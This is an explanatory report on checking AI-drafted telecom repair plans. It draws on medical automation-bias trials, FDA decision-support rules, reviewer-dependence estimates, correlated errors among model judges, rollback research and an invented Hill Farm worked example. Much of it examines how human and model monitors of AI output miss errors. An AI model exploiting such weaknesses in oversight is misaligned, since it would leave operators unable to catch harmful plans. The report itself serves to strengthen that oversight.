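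Routine telecom faults are also too numerous for a full second inspection. Suppose an operator has 200 faults a night, each with a repair plan that takes half an hour to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of more than 12 engineers. If only ten of the plans contain an action on the short list, reviewing those ten takes five hours. The other 190 still need automatic checks, and skipping their full review is justified only if the list includes the dangerous actions.

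For most of those 190, an undetected mistake would cause slow data or a wasted trip. Sending a second person to a remote cabinet to inspect each replaced fuse would cost far more than the occasional repeat visit, and a voltage reading taken from the operations centre gives much of the same assurance. At a site with no overlapping coverage, however, a minor job can cut off the only route to emergency help.

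Full verification and validation would also be too slow for a new fault that no approved block covers. Operators could instead adapt the nuclear rule for departures. If an outage is causing serious harm and no approved procedure fits, a designated senior engineer could authorise a new changing step, preferably one that is easy to reverse. The operator would record why the step could not wait and put it through the normal tests before anyone used it again.

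## Medicine: can the expert really check the advice?

An engineer who approves a model's repair plan is in much the same position as a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis. Both are usually busy experts who can reject the advice. Researchers have run randomised trials of how well doctors check such advice, sometimes making it deliberately wrong, and doctors followed wrong advice often enough to cast doubt on approval by a single expert. US law nevertheless exempts some medical software from regulation partly because a doctor can check its advice.

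### Which advice US law leaves to the doctor

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four criteria, set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
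2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, how they built and tested it, and what data it needs. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient data. In the five-step power plan, the equivalent would be a note that one radio unit had returned no voltage reading.

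Time pressure alone can prevent software from being exempt from device regulation. The FDA considers that a tool for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. A program that estimates a patient's general risk of heart trouble can be exempt, but it is still a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA gives no general cut-off in hours for this criterion.

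The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act urgently. The law firm Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) also reports that the FDA relaxed its rules in January. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. Now one is enough if only one is clinically appropriate. This makes the doctor's review more important, since a doctor who sees one option has nothing on the screen to compare it with. An engineer who gets one plan from Ericsson's system has the same difficulty.

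By the FDA's reasoning, an engineer's approval could count for a fuse replacement planned for next week, but not for restarting a base station that is already down. That distinction seems sensible for mobile networks too. The fourth criterion is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to enable. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't generally ask developers to show that doctors catch wrong advice.

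### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half the physicians got sound recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

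Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. For the participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

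The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. That average appears to cover all six patients, and both groups got sound advice for three of them. If those three contributed nothing to the difference, the difference for the other three was about 28 points. Also, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and it could hardly have misled the rest.

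However, the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Good advice may have raised the first group's score, so some of the difference could reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Half the recommendations in the second group were wrong, far more than users would tolerate in a real tool. Physicians who noticed one error might have become suspicious of the rest, while the lack of a real patient might have made others less careful. The trial had 44 participants in one country, so the exact figure matters less than the finding that training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice.

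Long experience isn't full protection either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

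| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Just ten good suggestions beforehand were enough to produce this effect, and an engineer who has seen 200 good power-alarm plans in a row has far more reason to trust the next one.

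*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring trial, in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 of those, about a tenth, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. The pathologists didn't necessarily correct the other 108, because they may have made some of the same mistakes unaided. But the trial does show that a model that is rarely wrong can do little harm in total, even if some of its errors get past the expert.

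### What helps against automation bias?

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. An engineer who follows a plan and restarts the wrong radio unit makes the first kind of error, and one who doesn't notice that a plan lacks the traffic diversion makes the second.

One remedy is to have experts form their own judgement before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

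In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or about a third, so writing down an answer first doesn't reliably protect it. It may still help, but everyone in the study judged first, so there is no comparison group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians who used AI, for either a first or a second opinion, outperformed colleagues who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* does not report which order better protected physicians from the model's mistakes.

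Showing sources is another common remedy, but Chanda and colleagues' results give reason for caution. Their physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. The table covers only cases in which either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
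| Model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but about two thirds accepted it when one did. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the cause could run the other way, since physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that an engineer will trust a plan more if it cites a genuine Nokia procedure, even one for the wrong product. The screen should therefore show which product and software version each source covers, next to that source, and which ones are installed at the site.

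The evidence on whether explanations help clinicians judge AI advice is mixed. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Physicians were less likely to trust wrong outputs or distrust correct ones with an agentic model, whose tool use they could verify, than with a model that only reasoned. But these were two different models, so the visible tool use may not explain the result.

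A second opinion from other models has done better in a trial. In 2026, Qazi's university in Lahore repeated the experiment with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each patient, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

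The trial is the best evidence here for any remedy, but the interval is wide, and the group got both cues together, so we can't tell which one worked. Three models can also miss the same error. If all of them accept a restart without a traffic diversion, the engineer sees a green light on a dangerous plan and may check it less closely than with no light at all.

An operator could extend these experiments to daily work by occasionally slipping a defective plan into an engineer's queue, with software that prevents it from running, and telling the engineer straight afterwards whether they caught it. This would measure how well the review works, but none of these trials tested whether it would also keep reviewers alert. Planted errors must be rare, because an engineer who expects half the plans to be fake will read them more carefully than usual. During a serious outage, reviewing them would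 delay repairs that callers need.

The case for limiting workload is plausible but mostly indirect. The physicians in Lahore had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient and still accepted errors. An engineer with thirty plans to approve in an hour has two minutes for each and would probably not do better. But neither Qazi and colleagues nor Chanda and colleagues varied the time available, so their results don't show how many plans an hour are too many.

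### The model checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles by having AI check its clinicians. The clinicians examine the patient and enter their findings, diagnosis and treatment, and a tool called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, checks the entries in the background. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the work, and the clinician must acknowledge it but can still keep the original decision.

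Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had the AI decision-support tool with clinicians who did not. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups within each of 15 clinics. Of those who took part, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

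Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error in about 14 visits. They also made 32 percent fewer errors in taking the patient's history.

These are large effects for a tool that only comments on notes, but the panel graded notes as well, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. This applies especially to patient histories, where the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps. When two graders marked the same treatment, their scores on a five-point scale were within one point of each other only 67 percent of the time. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the graders and took part in the analysis. Two OpenAI models that graded the records found a 19 to 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, larger than the physicians found, which is another reason a model's maker should not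 rely on its own models as judges.

Clinicians did not always act on the alerts. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group whose alerts were hidden. The rate fell to 20 percent after Penda made the software faster and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. In early tests, the advice also came too late, when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy, and clinicians found it awkward to take back what they had just said. An alert about a missing traffic diversion would likewise have to appear before the engineer locks the gateway.

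The checks also took time. Sofi, in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, reports that the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Sofi also reports two patient deaths that might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

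The panel found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that ended with a green mark, compared with 68 percent of those that ended with a red alert. The colours therefore helped show which visits were more likely to contain errors, but a clinician who took a green mark as proof of good treatment would have missed many errors.

Fewer errors in the notes have not yet led to healthier patients. A later trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, this time with Gates Foundation funding, had fewer patients but mainly measured their health, with experts judging whether treatment had failed. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the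 tool, but the result was not statistically significant. News coverage that mentions only the 23 percent decrease leaves out that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

The outcome may be too rare to measure. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Operators would face the same problem if they judged a checking tool by whether major outages fell. They would have to count smaller failures instead, such as repairs that engineers had to reverse.

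### From doctors to network engineers

The reversed arrangement, in which engineers write the plan and the model checks it, suits mobile networks partly because the model's mistakes can do less harm. A model that drafts plans can introduce an error, such as leaving out the traffic diversion. If a checker misses that omission in an engineer's plan, the operator is no worse off than before, provided that engineers haven't come to rely on the green mark. At Optus, where people chose the procedure, a checker that prompted engineers to confirm where emergency calls would go during the lock might have stopped the work. But an operator that uses a model only as a checker gives up the fast drafts it bought the system for. It could keep most of the speed by letting the model draft the read-only steps and having engineers write the steps that change the network, which the model then checks.

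Engineers probably also tend to accept plausible suggestions, since nothing in the experiments depends on medicine in particular, but the size of the effect may differ. Engineers have a harder task in one respect, because a written case usually contains the facts a physician needs to recognise a wrong diagnosis, whereas the document given to the three Nokia reviewers contained no hint of what was missing. However, engineers can often test a diagnosis within seconds by reading a counter or looking up planned work, and they can reverse some mistaken changes, while a doctor can't undo an operation.

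None of the telecom trials described earlier measured how often engineers catch a wrong plan, but an operator could measure this at little cost by adapting the Lahore experiment. It could give one group of engineers sound plans for faults on a test network, a second group the same plans with a few planted defects, and a third group only the manuals and live data. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a flawed plan is worse than no plan, which Qazi and colleagues could not determine. Some of the defects should be missing steps, and some of the engineers should take the test at 3 a.m.

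## One repair plan taken through a full set of checks

One repair can show how checks from telecoms, aviation, nuclear power and medicine might fit together. The site, readings and mistakes in this example are invented.

Hill Farm is a base station at the edge of a town, with three cells and one radio unit for each. At 1am the unit for cell 2 reports its fourth input power failure in a day, although it recovers within seconds each time. A model drafts this plan:

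1. Read the power failure counter, voltage and current of the radio unit.
2. Move traffic from cell 2 to the neighbouring cells.
3. Lock cell 2.
4. Restart the radio unit.
5. Unlock cell 2 and check that the alarm has cleared.

The plan moves the traffic before applying the lock, which the Optus procedure did not do. But the lock command is out of date, the plan has no rollback, some homes would lose all coverage, and the restart wouldn't fix the fault.

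### Seven checks at Hill Farm

| Check | Who performs it | What they need to see | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and versions | Software; a documentation engineer resolves mismatches | Installed equipment and software release; the releases each manual covers | On the installed release, the lock command ends calls at once |
| Automatic rules | Software, with rules that operations engineers wrote | The exact commands, live alarms, planned work | No saved settings, no time limit on the lock |
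| Simulation | Radio planning engineer | Coverage map, current traffic, neighbours' spare capacity | About 30 homes have no other cell |
| Independent review | An engineer who had no part in the draft | Raw readings first, then the plan and earlier results | A restart won't repair the power supply |
| Limited execution | Engineer on shift | The result of each step before the next one | Twelve phones are still on cell 2 after step 2 |
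| Monitoring | Operations centre | Call failures by number dialled, emergency test calls | Data works after the restart but emergency calls fail |
| Rollback | Engineer on shift, technician on site | Saved settings, later changes, a working connection | Restoring the old settings would erase a colleague's change |

For the first check, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network operations, recommends recording each document's source, validity period and level of trust. It treats configuration baselines as authoritative but manuals only as advice. That ranking suits Hill Farm, where the manual is genuine but describes an older release. However, a version check can't catch errors in a manual that is current.

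Bilal and colleagues also explain that even a sound rule check covers only the properties somebody has modelled, and that it fails if its data are stale or the equipment doesn't do what the command specifies. If the alarm feed froze at midnight, a rule requiring both neighbours to be working could pass at 1am with one of them down. The software should therefore also reject readings more than, say, five minutes old.

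Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent could run a network simulation to estimate the effect of a configuration change. Having separate software supply the live data would be safer, because a model that has picked the wrong cell for its plan would probably simulate the wrong cell too. At Hill Farm, the simulation shows that the neighbouring cells have enough capacity but don't reach about 30 homes in a hollow. A rival network may cover those homes, but the operator shouldn't count on it. Most affected Optus callers never reached another network. iTnews' *Labor orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation* also reports that an estimated 1.7 million Samsung phones in Australia had firmware that tied emergency calls to a now-closed 3G network.

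The reviewing engineer should get more than the model's explanation. Bilal and colleagues propose a bundle with the exact change, its preconditions, the completed checks, the staged rollout, the rollback triggers and links to the evidence. They add that having the bundle doesn't ensure a good approval decision. In this example, the reviewer starts with the readings and asks for one the model didn't request, the voltage at the cabinet. It holds steady at 53 volts while the voltage at the radio unit drops to 38, which points to a fault in the cable or a connector. A restart would have cleared the alarm only until the next voltage drop.

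The reviewer replaces the remote restart with a site visit. A technician will repair the connector the following night, which still requires locking the cell and restarting the unit. The software checks then run again because the plan's text has changed.

### Running the plan and getting back

The engineer runs one step at a time. The simulation predicted that only a few phones would remain on cell 2 after step 2, but twelve remain, so the engineer pauses and finds that one neighbouring cell has rejected the extra traffic. Software can enforce such pauses. STRATUS, a system described in *POLAR* (2026), divides a repair into small transactions, saves the state before each one and has an undo agent reverse the recorded actions if a severity score worsens. *POLAR* objects that people can audit this kind of rollback only after the event. An operator could address this by having engineers approve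 the reverse sequence beforehand.

After the repair, the alarm clears and data flows, but two of three emergency test calls fail. Restoring the traffic settings wouldn't help. The engineer should lock the cell again, because a cell that stays on the air without carrying emergency calls can keep phones from searching for another cell. For the same reason, Australia has required operators since November 2025 to "wilt" base stations that have lost their core network. Wilting stops a base station from serving phones, which forces emergency calls onto another network, as ACMA explains. The 30 homes with no other cell are at risk whether this one is locked or on the air, so the technician stays on site with a spare radio unit until the test calls succeed.

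Rollback needs as much preparation as the repair. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that covers software versions as well as the old configuration. Restoring even a complete copy can cause damage. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi restored saved files after somebody else had edited them, and that person's work was lost. At Hill Farm, a colleague has adjusted a neighbouring cell since the engineer saved the settings, so the software should restore only the settings that still have the value the plan gave them.

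The engineer also needs access to management tools that still works if the core fails. Rogers lost its management network along with its core. Australian operators must now keep remote access to their management tools during a core failure, according to Critical Comms' *ACMA approves new rules to strengthen Triple Zero*. Research on agents offers little help. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer dealt with effects outside the agent's own memory.

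### How much review each action needs

Running all seven checks on every voltage reading would be impractical. The operator can decide how thoroughly to review each action based on what it could do and whether it can be undone.

| Level | Example | Review before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading the voltage | Source and rule checks; engineers inspect a sample later |
| Reversible, one site | Locking a cell whose area its neighbours cover | Add a simulation and one engineer |
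| Many sites | Changing a handover setting at 200 sites | Add a lab test, a second engineer and a trial at one site |
| Emergency-call path | Locking a gateway, or the only cell in a valley | Two engineers, emergency test calls and a rehearsed rollback, even for one site |

A plan takes the level of its most serious step. Hill Farm looked like a second-level job until the simulation found the 30 homes, which moved it to the fourth level.

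These levels adapt published schemes. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for computer security teams, has three levels. Some actions run freely and are logged, reversible ones run after another AI agent has checked the reasoning, and irreversible ones, such as disconnecting a computer, wait for a person. Bilal and colleagues define four levels by how much authority the whole system has, from a read-only assistant to a closed loop that makes changes within narrow limits, and they require more evidence and stronger safeguards at each higher level. They find that published evidence is fairly strong for assistants that only read and diagnose but much less complete for systems that make changes, so the upper levels of any such scheme, including this one, rest on less experience.

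Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by reversibility alone. For exact restoration, they require that the earlier state was fully recorded, that a person or agent can write it back without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Locking a cell meets the first two conditions, because an engineer can unlock it in seconds. It fails the third if a caller couldn't reach an ambulance while the cell was locked, because unlocking it doesn't undo the effect on that caller. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it, so approval doesn't make the lock any more reversible.

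Assigning the classes takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 went up. An operator should therefore have a second person classify its actions, and use the higher level where the two people disagree.

A change board doesn't count as one of the engineers in the table. *Implementing technology change*, by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examines more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Yet 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes. This doesn't prove that the boards were useless, because major changes are harder and teams may withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. But *Streamlining change approval*, from the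 software delivery research programme DORA, reports no evidence that formal outside approval lowers failure rates, and recommends peer review instead.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a model writes 200 plans a week and 5 percent of them, or ten, are defective. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of defects lets one through each week. That miss rate is an assumption, and the real one is probably higher because of automation bias.

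If a second reviewer has the same miss rate and makes mistakes independently of the first, 0.1 defective plans get through each week, or about five a year. But the second reviewer sees the same documents, so whatever made a defect hard for the first to spot is still there. If the second reviewer misses half of the defective plans the first one missed, 0.5 get through each week, or 26 a year.

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to estimate this effect, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). If *k* is the chance of a miss on its own, the chance after an earlier miss is (1 + 6*k*)/7 for "moderate" dependence and (1 + *k*)/2 for "high" dependence.

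| Dependence between reviewers | Second reviewer misses, of those the first missed | Defective plans left per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 23% | 0.23 |
| High | 55% | 0.55 |
| Complete | 100% | 1.00 |

These formulas have limited support. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook's values had no documented technical basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from 20 percent dependence to complete dependence. They list only eight pairs of actions, with at most 16 trials each, and every pair listed had at least one shared failure, which may push the estimates up. The students were also performing successive steps, not reviewing each other's work. So 50 percent is reasonable only as a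 planning figure.

A second model is not an independent reviewer either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found lower correlations, which made ten judges worth about 3.5 independent votes. Neither experiment used repair plans. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) may be the most useful to an operator choosing a checker. It found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. Using a checker from a different vendor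 therefore helps, but it may help less than expected if both models are highly accurate.

At half an hour per plan, the first reviewer spends 100 hours a week and stops nine defective plans, or one for every 11 hours. A second reviewer spends another 100 hours and stops between 0.45 and 0.9 more, or one for every 110 to 220 hours. That is far too much time to spend preventing a wrong voltage reading, but the second review is worthwhile if it prevents a blocked gateway.

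### What a clean record proves

After some months without an accident, the operator will want to review less. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk that is still plausible after such a record. As with Rogers's upgrade phases, the chance that *n* plans all cause no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the risk of each. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for a small *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who report series of more than 30 cases without complications.

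An operator needs about 3,000 harmless plans, with no failures, to claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 plan in 1,000 causes harm. At 200 plans a week, that takes 15 weeks. ZTE's 95 percent threshold would require only 60 harmless plans. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the upper limit on the rate of harm to about 1 in 630.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability. A model update breaks the second condition because the new version, even if it is better, has a different chance of writing a harmful plan, which the old record didn't measure. A new type of fault causes a similar problem because the trials didn't include it. If only 60 of the 3,000 plans restarted a radio unit, the upper limit for restarts is 1 in 20, however many voltage readings went well. Fifty plans based on the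 same page of a manual are not independent trials, since they would all repeat any mistake on that page.

After each update, an operator can give the new version the stored faults from the old record and compare its commands with the old ones. Engineers have to review and test any commands that differ, but the old results still show what the identical ones do on the same equipment.

### A short assurance case

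An assurance case, often called a safety case, combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety outright from claims that hold only under stated constraints. The second kind suits repair plans better because an engineer can check the constraints before each job. A fictitious case might read:

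| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Remote restarts of one type of radio unit need only one reviewer |
| Constraints | One software release, one version of the model, and neighbours that cover the whole area |
| Evidence | 600 supervised restarts without a reported failed emergency call; 50 planted defects, of which the checks and the reviewer together caught 49; 30 rehearsed rollbacks |
| Strongest objection | Hardly anyone would have made an emergency call during those restarts |

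By the rule of three, 600 clean restarts give an upper limit of 1 in 200 on the failure rate. But if a cell carries one emergency call a week and each restart takes it off the air for ten minutes, only 0.6 calls would be expected, on average, during all 600 restarts. More likely than not, nobody tried to call, in which case the record would look the same even if every emergency call during a restart was bound to fail.

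The operator could answer this by placing two emergency test calls from the edge of the area during every restart and counting those. Until it does, the evidence doesn't support the claim, and restarts should keep their second reviewer. Hill Farm would need a second reviewer anyway, because its neighbouring sites don't cover the hollow.

### When waiting costs more than the mistake

The cell at Hill Farm works between interruptions, so a day's delay does little harm. Suppose instead that a site serving 1,000 people is completely down. A 15-minute review adds 15,000 user minutes of lost service. If 5 percent of plans are defective and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those, the review stops a bad plan 4.5 percent of the time. It therefore reduces lost service on average only if a bad plan would add more than 333,000 user minutes, or about five and a half more hours without service for those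 1,000 people. Many mistakes at a site that is already down would do less harm than that. But if the plan also touches a gateway that serves a million people, 20 seconds without service there would lose as many user minutes.

So when a site is already down, the reviewer should first ask what else the plan could break. If it could break nothing else, the automatic checks and a two-minute review may be enough. The engineer can also read the later steps while the software collects the readings. User minutes are an incomplete measure, since one failed emergency call may matter more than all the rest.

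The FCA found that 1.5 percent of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes, even though firms had shortened the checks. This mildly supports faster review in a crisis, but the FCA suggests that firms may have overlooked some new incidents because they were already dealing with an open one.

Shi and colleagues estimate that approval gates make up about 15 percent of the workflow in Ericsson's system. They don't say how much of the repair time the gates take, which an operator would need to know.

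### Approving templates instead of plans

An operator can do most of the review before a fault occurs by approving a template for each common job. The model only fills in blanks such as the site, as it does with the approved blocks modelled on nuclear practice, but with a template, engineers have also tested the whole sequence of steps. In *MobiLLM* (2025), a research system for countering attacks on open radio networks, the model similarly chooses among actions that people have written and supplies the parameters. Fixed code then carries out the actions.

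If a template takes 20 hours to analyse and test, and engineers use it 400 times a year, the work comes to three minutes per repair. Templates also make the rule of three more useful, because the commands stay the same when the model changes.

Templates create risks of their own. The model can choose the wrong template, as it might with Nokia's two power procedures, or enter the wrong cell. A mistake in a template also reaches every site that uses it, while a mistake in a single plan usually affects only one site. Each template therefore needs an owner, an expiry date tied to the software release, and a first trial at a few sites.

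Templates are still better for most routine repairs. At night, engineers only have to confirm the choice of template, the values filled into it and the live conditions. At Hill Farm, a good restart template would have contained the current lock command and the rollback, but someone would still have had to notice the hollow and the bad connector.
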